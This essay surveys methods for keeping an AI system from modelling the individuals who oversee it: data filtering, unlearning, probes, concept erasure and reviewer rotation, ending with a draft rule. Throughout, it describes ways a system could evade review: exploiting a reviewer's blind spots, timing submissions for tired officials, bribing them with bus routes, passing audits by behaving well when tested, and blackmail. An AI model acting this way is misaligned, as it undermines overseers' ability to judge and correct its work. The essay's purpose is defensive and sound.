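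Dropping every document that mentions an overseer would also remove general knowledge of people. Council minutes that mention an official, for example, also record what riders complained about. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens instead, and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. An unfiltered model could match it on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when they filtered whole documents. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

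Token filtering probably works better because models learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from stray phrases in English documents. Half a sentence about an official in a long news report could teach a system something about her.

If developers can separate medicine from biology, they can perhaps separate knowledge of one official from knowledge of officials in general. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) proposes training a model to predict only words that appear in the documents of at least two people, a threshold developers can raise. Applied to the panel, this rule would hide the name of a tram line that only one official mentions and keep "cost table", which they all use. It would not hide a habit described in ordinary words, such as "approved without reading the appendix", unless developers also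 looked for unusual combinations of words.

Removing one person's details from training data can affect what a model memorises about others. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, trained models on text containing email addresses, each of which appeared once. Some addresses that they could not extract at first became extractable after the model had trained on similar text. They found 177 such cases, and all but 10 disappeared when they removed later text that overlapped with the names in the addresses. They found that retraining without one person's details could also cause the model to memorise another's. Developers who delete one official's records should check what the model can reproduce about her colleagues, and check again after each later round of training.

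Filtering also has to start early. *DETER* (2026) reports that delaying it weakens the effect, and explores using the excluded text to make a model harder to train on the subject afterwards. Such resistance would suit an overseer better than ignorance alone, because a deployed system may keep learning from her verdicts. But a method for resisting training on biology may not stop a system from learning one reviewer's taste.

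### Removing knowledge after training

Most developers will start with a model that has already been trained on text about their overseers. *Unlearning* means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In *TOFU*, an early test of unlearning, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, trained models on 20 questions and answers about each, and then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For comparison, they trained other models without the data on those authors. None of the existing unlearning methods they tried worked effectively. The invented authors resemble overseers in one respect, since a model has seen only a little text about either. Maini and colleagues thought that such people should be much easier to forget than a former president.

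*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested the harder case with 200 famous people. A model made to forget the novelist Stephen King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. The table gives some results for a version of Llama 3, an open language model, made to forget one person at a time. The scores, out of 100, measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's output.

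| Method | Direct questions about the person | Filling in blanks about the person | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 86 | 91 |
| Training it to say that it doesn't know | 13 | 73 | 67 |
| Instructing it to act as if it had forgotten | 2 | 26 | 56 |
| Training it away from text about the person | 21 | 33 | 73 |

The model trained to answer "I don't know" could still complete most sentences about the person. Every method in the table also damaged neighbouring facts, some of which count as general knowledge. Removing many people at once was even harder. With one common method, the model began to collapse when Jin and colleagues removed 30 people. Removing a panel of three overseers might be manageable, but a company with thousands of raters would need another method.

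A model can also score low after unlearning because it no longer outputs the information, even though its weights, the numbers it learned in training, still contain it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a strict standard under which an answer is gone only if the weights would be the same had the answer been different. They applied unlearning to several groups of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained the model on four of the groups and tested it on a fifth. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so any improvement had to come from knowledge still in the weights. For facts learned in the original training, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy of a model that had not undergone unlearning.

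One of their experiments comes close to the narrow proposal. They taught a model the birthdays of invented people, then made it hide some of the birthdays while continuing to give others. Its accuracy on the hidden ones fell to 35%, but retraining on part of the hidden set quickly brought it back to 83%. Hiding three officials while keeping everyone else would be the same kind of task.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, taught models that handle both text and images about 60 invented people, then removed five. With one method, the largest Qwen model's accuracy on direct questions about those five fell from 99% to 14%. Among facts it could originally recall in both directions, it could still supply the detail from the name only 4% of the time, but the name from the detail 60% of the time. It also became more likely to confirm that two pieces of evidence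 belonged to the same person, from 65% to 78%, although every pair in that test matched, so a general tendency to answer yes would also raise the score. A system like this might be unable to answer questions about a named official and still recognise her from a remark.

Shared traits survived much better than unique ones. Averaged over several models and versions of the method, Sun and colleagues could recover a forgotten person's nationality 83% of the time but their ID number only 31% of the time. The retained people also had nationalities, so training continued to reinforce those answers. We should expect roughly the same from the narrow proposal, since a system that keeps general knowledge will keep whatever an official has in common with others. That is reassuring only if her blind spots are unusual. The method also reduced the model's accuracy on direct questions about the people it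 was supposed to remember, from 100% to 64%.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, explain why unlearning is usually both damaging and easy to reverse. When a model processes text about dangerous biology, its strongest patterns are general ones, for common words and for terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks", while the dangerous details lie in weaker patterns. Older methods mostly change the strong patterns, which harms ordinary knowledge, and retraining on similar text soon restores those patterns. RepSelect reduces changes to the strong patterns and works mainly on the weak ones. In text about an official, the strong patterns would presumably concern officials, transport and committees, so the method is aimed at the separation that the narrow proposal requires.

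After an attempt to restore the forgotten material, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers was 4 to 40 times that of the best of five older methods, including on facts about real people. Large multiples are easier to reach, though, when the older methods often achieved very little. On a dataset of abusive text, RepSelect reduced the probability by about 13% per token. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds, so a 50-token answer keeps almost none of its original probability. But a prediction that an official will approve a design needs only one token, so the reduction would not compound.

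A model that doesn't relearn removed knowledge may simply be broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 altered models with a relearning attack. Two methods had changed mainly the targeted knowledge, and the models they produced regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on it. Models that regained little had often lost their general abilities as well. Developers should therefore ask for evidence that a system still designs good networks before they believe that it has forgotten its reviewers.

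### Reading what a model believes about its user

Even a system that starts with no information about an overseer can gain some during a conversation. What it infers about the person it is dealing with is encoded in a pattern in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. This pattern is called the *user representation*. Researchers can look for it with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Suppose a model has three activations, 1.5, 0.5 and 3, and a probe for "this user is a transport engineer" has the weights 2, -1 and 0. The total is 2.5, which the standard conversion turns into a probability of 92%. Researchers train the probe by finding weights that give the right answers on labelled examples.

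In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained such probes on an open chat model that is now old, using 5,120 activations at a time. The best probes correctly identified users' age group, gender, education and social class in 94% to 98% of conversations outside their training data. Language models playing users of each type wrote all of these conversations, so stereotypes may account for some of the probes' accuracy. The dashboard showed 19 participants the model's representation of them as they chatted, and let them correct it.

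Developers can correct the system's model of its reader by adding a chosen pattern to its activations. Chen and colleagues changed one trait at a time and asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. Another model could then tell which answer was meant for which kind of user in 93% to 100% of cases. Developers could use the same technique to set every reader to "typical official", which would preserve the system's general knowledge and make it treat all reviewers alike. But the edits also changed the chatbot's factual claims. It offered direct flights to Hawaii until the researchers set the user's social class to low, and then it said there were none. An AI transport designer with a false model of its reader might make similar errors about buses.

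The dashboard's traits describe types of people. To look for a model of particular overseers, developers could train a probe to predict each official's vote from the designer's activations. Accurate predictions alone would prove little, because a designer that knows which networks are good can predict most votes without knowing the voters. Split votes are more informative, because when two officials approve a design and one rejects it, all three have seen the same design. A probe that can pick out the dissenter has therefore probably found something about the individuals. The probe would still not show what the designer uses that knowledge for, which was Garrabrant's reason for wanting to exclude human models altogether.

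### Erasing the reviewer's identity

Developers can also try to delete one trait from the user representation instead of setting the representation to a chosen value. *Linear concept erasure* changes activations so that a linear probe can't recover the trait. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for doing this with the smallest possible change. The formula makes the average activation the same for every value of the trait. A linear probe trained in the usual way can then do no better than one that ignores the activations.

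Take the trait "which reviewer is reading", with two officials who each read half of the designs. Suppose that one activation averages 3 when the first official is reading and 1 when the second is. A probe can tell them apart fairly well by checking whether the number is above 2. If the developers know who is reading, they subtract 1 in the first official's cases and add 1 in the second's. Both averages are then 2. In symbols, with *X* for the activations and *Z* for the trait, the erased version is

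*X*′ = *X* - Σ<sub>XZ</sub> Σ<sub>ZZ</sub><sup>+</sup> (*Z* - E[*Z*])

Here Σ<sub>XZ</sub> measures how the activations vary with the reviewer, Σ<sub>ZZ</sub><sup>+</sup> is the (generalised) inverse of the variance of the reviewer variable *Z*, and E[*Z*] is the average of *Z*. With *Z* equal to 1 for the first official and 0 for the second, Σ<sub>XZ</sub> is 0.5, the variance is 0.25 and E[*Z*] is 0.5. The correction is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the first official and 2 × (-0.5) = -1 for the second, as before. Another version of the formula doesn't require knowing who is reading.

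This removes very little of the system's general knowledge. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that erasing a trait with two values removes at most one direction from the activations, which in Chen's model had 5,120. Erasing the identities of a panel of three would remove at most two. The loss matters more if the reviewer's identity is correlated with something useful. For example, if the first official reads all the night routes, erasing her identity also blurs the difference between night and day. A variant called SPLINCE protects the information needed for a chosen task while equalising the averages.

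An activation can have the same average for two officials and still reveal which one is reading. Suppose it is always 2 for the first official. For the second, it is 1 in nine cases out of ten and 11 in the tenth, which also averages 2. A linear probe trained in the usual way can't use this difference. If it treats low numbers as a sign of the second official, it also treats 11 as overwhelming evidence for the first, and the penalty for that confident mistake cancels its gains. Yet every number other than 2 belongs to the second official, and even a single cut-off at 1.5 identifies the reader correctly 95% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the related point that equal averages don't stop a linear score from ranking cases usefully.

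The averages can also match overall but differ within one kind of work. On night routes, the activation might average 3 for the first official and 1 for the second, and the reverse on day routes. The system has information about which kind of route it is designing, so it could still distinguish the officials. A neural network can perform nonlinear calculations, so later layers may still be able to reconstruct a trait erased from an earlier one.

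*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes another method, which sets a linear predictor of the trait against an edit to the activations meant to block the prediction. An older approach trains the whole network against such an opponent, much as in Garrabrant's credit-scoring example. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that this could give false confidence. During training, the opponent's guesses about writers' demographic traits fell to chance on held-out examples. But a new classifier trained on the finished network's representations recovered those traits substantially more often than chance, across several tasks, traits and datasets. The network had learned to defeat one opponent while keeping much of the information.

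### Testing whether a system hides what it knows

A comment on Christiano's post about hiding information from AI raises a more basic problem with training a system until an adversary can't extract a fact from its activations. The adversary's performance measures what the system knows only if the adversary doesn't already know the fact. An adversary that already knows it will answer correctly whatever the activations contain.

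The problem is severe if the fact is what humans are like. Developers would have to train the adversary to answer questions about people, and it could learn about people from that training instead of from the system. Developers could limit the adversary's time or computing power for learning, but then the system might store its knowledge in a form too complicated for the weakened adversary to read.

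Facts about particular overseers are easier to keep from an adversary. Developers can assign officials to designs at random and not tell the adversary who is reading. They can also ask it to predict verdicts that the officials haven't given yet. Some of its success will still come from general knowledge, so developers also need to compare the system with a copy trained without the official's records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adversary predicts 70% of an official's verdicts from the designs alone, and 85% when it can also see the system's activations. The extra 15 points might come from a model of her or from the system's better understanding of transport. If the copy's activations raise the figure to 83%, only about two points depend on her records.

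Deeb and Roger made a similar comparison for their invented birthdays. A model that had never learned them reached at most 31% accuracy after retraining on the other birthdays, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Unlike those birthdays, an official's verdicts follow patterns. Anyone who has seen 50 of them can partly predict the next 50, so developers can't give an adversary half of her record and treat the rest as unknown.

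They might prefer to test a removal method by planting random facts about the officials, removing them and checking whether anything remains. But planted facts seem to be easier to remove than those a model learned in its original training. For two of the three unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tested on birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35% for planted facts, against more than 88% for original knowledge. A method that passed this test could still fail to remove what the system learned about a well-known researcher in its original training.

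If an adversary succeeds where the comparison fails, the system holds information about the overseer, but an adversary's failure doesn't show that the information is absent. Elazar and Goldberg's result suggests training several new adversaries after the system is finished, rather than relying on the one it was trained against.

### Changing who reviews

Organisations can also protect reviewers without changing the system, so it keeps all its general knowledge. They can withhold reviewers' names, but written comments still reveal a good deal about them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports that a language model can infer sensitive demographic traits from conversational style even after researchers remove names and everything that users disclosed about themselves. Replacing comments with tick boxes would hide the style but would tell the system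 less about what the officials want. Reporting only the panel's joint decision would also make it harder to work out how each member votes.

Rotation slows the system's learning. If three officials from a pool of 12 review each design, each official sees a quarter of the designs. At one design a week, the system would need about 60 years instead of 15 to collect 800 verdicts from one official. Rotating AI graders would gain very little time, because they work so fast. If the rota is published, the system can also hold back a flawed design until a week when the officials on duty are likely to approve it.

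Drawing the reviewer by lot after submission avoids this. In the earlier worked example, a reviewer passes 20% of bad designs, or 80% if the system exploits her blind spots. Suppose the system knows everyone in the pool but must choose its trick before the draw. If ten reviewers all have different blind spots, the trick will match the chosen reviewer's blind spots one time in ten, so 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26% of bad designs pass. In the last column, the system instead uses a general weakness of human judgement, which gets 40% of bad designs past any reviewer.

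| Reviewer | Bad designs that pass, individual blind spots only | Chance that an approved design is good | The same chance if the system can also use general weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | 80% | 11% | 11% |
| Drawn from three, all with different blind spots | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Drawn from ten, all with different blind spots | 26% | 28% | 20% |
| Drawn from ten, four of whom share a blind spot | 44% | 19% | 19% |

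With these numbers, drawing at random from only three people removes the system's whole advantage from knowing them individually. Enlarging the pool to ten adds nothing if the system can fall back on a trick that works on everyone. A shared blind spot restores some of the danger, so the pool should contain people who make different mistakes. Ten engineers from one department may be a worse choice than three people with different training. Shared blind spots are a serious limit for AI graders, which make many of the same errors.

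Drawing reviewers by lot from a pool protects a review much less if developers train the system on the pool's verdicts, because training will favour whatever gets past most of the pool's members. An organisation that uses such a draw should therefore keep some reviewers' verdicts out of training.

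## What a rule against modelling overseers would say

To use any of these methods, developers have to decide exactly what a system may know, and about whom. Lawmakers and AI companies have already made similar distinctions for other purposes.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the amendments of July 2026 added bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material but did not change the wording on emotions.

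The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Recital 18, part of the Act's preamble, excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The ban therefore covers a system that detects that a bus driver is angry, but not one that detects that he is tired. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a system that counts how often a newsreader smiles is not doing emotion recognition unless it concludes that she is happy. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) describes the Commission's guidelines as non-binding. The medical exception is narrow and doesn't allow an employer to look for burnout or depression.

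This looks a lot like a rule that permits physiological knowledge of a particular person but forbids psychological knowledge. It would even protect the transport panel, since the officials are at work when they review a design. A system that watched them on a video call and inferred that one of them was bored would break the rule.

But the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data. According to the European Commission, that includes the way someone types but not what they write. A system could therefore read an official's comments and conclude that long tables make her impatient. Her past verdicts, which are probably the best guide to her future ones, aren't biometric data either. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Many of an AI model's overseers work at that stage.

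The exemption for fatigue doesn't suit overseers. A tired official is more likely to miss a bad route, so a system that knew only how tired she was could choose the right moment to submit one. The Act is meant to protect workers and students from employers and schools that have power over them, and it exempts fatigue because detecting a driver's fatigue prevents accidents. An overseer is supposed to have power over the system, and the worry is that the system will undermine that power.

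The guidelines' discussion of crime prediction is more useful here. The Act restricts systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime, and the European Commission explains that applying a group profile to a specific individual counts as profiling that individual. A map of burglary rates describes places, but a system that uses the map to judge someone who lives in an area with many burglaries is assessing a person. Similarly, it is general knowledge that officials who ask about transfers have usually skipped the appendix, but a system that applies this to the official who has just asked is profiling that official.

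### OpenAI's rule on political persuasion

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, restricts how a model uses its knowledge of people, not what it knows. The October 2025 version forbids content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". Neither developers nor users can override this rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to it in their summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates, although both updates included unspecified minor edits.

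The test is whether the content is for a particular person or group and exploits what sets them apart. A model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the audience is broad. It may not write a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities, or posts that use the economic anxieties of Britons aged 18 to 25 to turn them against the government. Because it covers groups such as young Britons, the rule is stricter than the narrow proposal, which treats knowledge of types of people as general. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* add a prohibition on "scaled campaign messaging", which depends more on volume than on tailoring.

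In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says that he cares about AI policy and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model may use these details to choose relevant information, and it may give general arguments for the other candidate. It must not tailor the persuasion to him, even though he asked to be persuaded, because otherwise anyone could get tailored arguments by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

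So the model may use what it knows about him to inform him but not to persuade him. Garrabrant doubted that an inspector could ever see this kind of difference inside a system. OpenAI applies it to the model's answers, which people can at least read, but informing and persuading are hard to tell apart there too. A model can change a worried father's vote by choosing which facts to point him to, without arguing for anything.

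### What assistants learn about their users

Assistants have been gaining knowledge of the people who direct them. In June 2025, OpenAI listed "personalize responses using memory" among the tools of its o3-pro model. By January 2026, ChatGPT users could set its style, warmth and emoji use in a personalisation menu. An update that month made the default personality better at adapting its tone to the context, so that exchanges would feel "smoother and more natural".

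OpenAI also has safety reasons for its models to know something about their users. In October 2025, it updated GPT-5 to recognise signs of distress and direct people to crisis services. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. The EU's ban doesn't apply to a chatbot that recognises distress in typed messages, even if the user is at work, because the chatbot infers the emotion from text. The European Commission plans to monitor emotional support chatbots in later reviews of the bans, according to digitalGOV's *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*.

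Following instructions can also require knowledge of the user. A user's implicit wishes can override the lowest-ranking rules in the *Model Spec*, and OpenAI lists the user's history as one source of evidence about those wishes. A model without that history would need explicit instructions more often. Personalisation in ChatGPT can't override the higher-ranking rules, so a stored note that someone enjoys a forceful argument wouldn't allow it to tailor political persuasion to that person.

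### A draft rule for the transport designer

A rule for the system that designs transport networks could combine the EU's approach with OpenAI's. It would restrict knowledge, as the EU does, but based on whom the knowledge is about. It would also require checks on the system's output, as OpenAI's rule does. The threshold of 50 people is only an example.

1. An overseer is anyone whose decision can accept, reject, correct or stop the system's work. This includes every member of the pool of reviewers, anyone whose ratings train the system, and the clerk who carries messages between the system and the panel.
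2. The system may use any knowledge of passengers that describes a group of at least 50 people. It may not apply such knowledge to an individual overseer.
3. The system may know what the panel wants from a written brief that the panel issues jointly. It may ask questions, and the panel gives one joint answer to each.
4. The system may not receive or search for an overseer's name, individual verdicts, messages, recordings, reading times or personal details. Developers may not train it on the verdicts of the reviewers who will judge its final design.
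5. Before the system starts work, and after every update, outside testers check whether its designs change with the reviewer.
6. An overseer who is also a passenger stays in the passenger data as one of a group. The system may not keep a separate record of her.

The draft counts only people who decide about the system's own work as overseers. If it also counted the mayor, who can dismiss the officials, and the voters, who can dismiss the mayor, every adult passenger would be an overseer. The draft includes the clerk because, with the other channels closed, the clerk is the one person the system deals with regularly. Over a year, the system might learn that this clerk softens every objection. Using standard forms and changing the clerk from time to time would help.

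The system could know a lot about a city's 900 night-shift nurses as a group, but it could not have a profile of chief transport engineers if the city had only one. Nobody can directly stop the system from applying a general pattern to an official, so the second clause relies heavily on the fourth. The system has little to apply the pattern to if it doesn't know who is reading and never sees that person's words.

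Using the brief takes some of the panel's time and leaves out information the system could use. Suppose an official rejects a design because the hospital's staff can't get home. The clerk sends the system a requirement, "hospital staff must be able to travel after midnight", but withholds the official's comment, which might have shown that she would accept a shared taxi. The system can ask, but if the panel meets once a week and takes one question per meeting, the ten answers needed to choose among 1,024 networks would take ten weeks. Sending the questions together would cut this to a week, if none depends on an earlier answer.

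Reading times are on the list because document software can record which pages someone opens. Such a log would show if an official never looked at the appendix on transfers, although nobody would think of the log as a psychological profile. The panel should also set the submission date in advance, so that the system can't wait for a Friday evening when everyone is tired.

To check the fifth clause, testers could give a copy of the system the same brief twice, naming a different official as the reviewer each time. An engineer who doesn't know which design was for which official would then try to match them. Over 100 pairs, guessing would give about 50 correct matches, and 60 or more only about 3% of the time, so a score of 60 would justify a closer look. The test would also flag harmless tailoring, and a system could pass it by behaving well whenever it detects signs of a test, or by using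 a trick that works on everybody.

Existing audits mostly work differently. *SpecEval* (2025) automatically turns a company's published rules into test prompts and has AI models judge whether the answers comply. It focuses on whether the company's rules, its models' answers and its models' judgements of those answers agree. This method could work for a rule against writing manipulative letters, because a judge can often recognise such a letter by reading it. It would be much weaker for a rule against modelling overseers, because a design that hides its worst route from one official may look ordinary until someone compares it with the design for another.

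### When a reviewer takes the bus

The EU guidelines deal with a problem much like the one raised by the reviewer who is also a passenger. Cameras that look for aggressive behaviour at a football stadium will inevitably scan the security staff, who are at work. The European Commission places such systems outside the ban because assessing the staff isn't their main objective. But organisations using these systems must take precautions against screening employees and make sure the employees aren't harmed by the system.

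The same approach works for most transport data. If an official is one of 3,000 daily riders on a line, removing her would change the count by about 0.03%, so there is no reason to do it. At a stop where four people board at 5:40 in the morning, someone could work out her routine from the figures, so the planners should merge them with those of neighbouring stops. If she complains as a rider that her bus is always late, the complaint can go into the data without her name.

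A bus network can also work as a bribe. A system that has the three officials' home addresses could give each of them a fast, frequent bus to the office, and all three might sincerely believe that the design was excellent. The system wouldn't need a model of how they think. Keeping the addresses out of its data prevents it from doing this deliberately, but addresses leak easily. After the design is final, an auditor who has the addresses should compare the service near the officials' homes with the service in similar streets.

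With these additions, the rule seems workable for a transport designer. It makes the review slower and rather impersonal, but the system keeps nearly all the information about riders that it needs.

### The same rule for a personal assistant

A personal assistant's user is its overseer, so the fourth clause would stop the assistant from receiving the user's messages, and nobody would want such an assistant. A looser version could allow messages but forbid any memory of earlier ones. A user who made 20 requests a day and had to explain the background to each for two minutes would then spend 40 minutes a day on explanations. If the rule also forbade the assistant to infer anything about the user, even within a conversation, it would remove the protections for teenagers and people in distress.

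A better rule for assistants would resemble OpenAI's and restrict how the assistant uses its knowledge. The assistant could fit its tone, examples and choice of restaurant to the user, but it could not change what it reports about its own work, such as whether a booking succeeded or how sure it is of an answer. It could add a warning because of something it knows about the user, such as an allergy, but it could not leave one out because the user dislikes bad news. It also could not use personal information to argue against being corrected or replaced.

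Developers can test much of this by changing only the user's profile. For example, they can give the assistant the same failed hotel booking with a patient user's profile and then an irritable user's, and check that it admits the failure to both. The same method would reveal the flattery that profiles produced in some models, if the assistant told one user he was in the wrong and reassured another about the same quarrel. It wouldn't catch a false confirmation that the assistant gives to everyone. For that, developers have to check whether the booking exists.

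Secrets remain a problem, because an assistant that manages someone's email will read any that it contains. A rule can forbid the assistant to use them against the user, but in Anthropic's blackmail experiment an explicit instruction of this kind reduced the threats without stopping them. The user could keep some folders closed to the assistant, but would then have to sort their own email.

### The same rule for a system graded by another AI

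Some of the draft applies easily to an AI grader. Developers can give the system a written marking scheme instead of the panel's brief, and testers can swap graders thousands of times in an afternoon. The ban on training with the reviewer's verdicts is harder to apply. A grader whose job is to train the system couldn't do that job under the ban, so the ban makes sense only for a separate grader that developers reserve for the final check.

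The larger difficulty is that "an individual overseer" has no clear meaning here. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one model as graders. If each copy is an individual, the system can't have a particular model of any of them, because whatever predicts one copy predicts the other 999 equally well. The rule would then permit the system to learn everything about them. If the copies together are one individual in a population of all the world's AI graders, the rule would forbid the system from learning almost anything about the grader model, including facts that developers publish in its documentation.

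The rule makes even less sense when the system and the grader are copies of the same model. The system can then predict the grader from its own reactions, so developers have no information to withhold. They would have to choose a different grader, which would restrict who oversees the system but leave its knowledge unchanged.

A grader can also have a second role, like the official who takes the bus. A transport designer might use another model all day to draft text and check sums, and that same model might then grade the result. The official could be hard to pick out among 3,000 riders, but the designer would have a complete record of its dealings with the model. The simplest solution is to forbid the double role, which is easy with software, though it would be absurd to ban an official from taking the bus to work.
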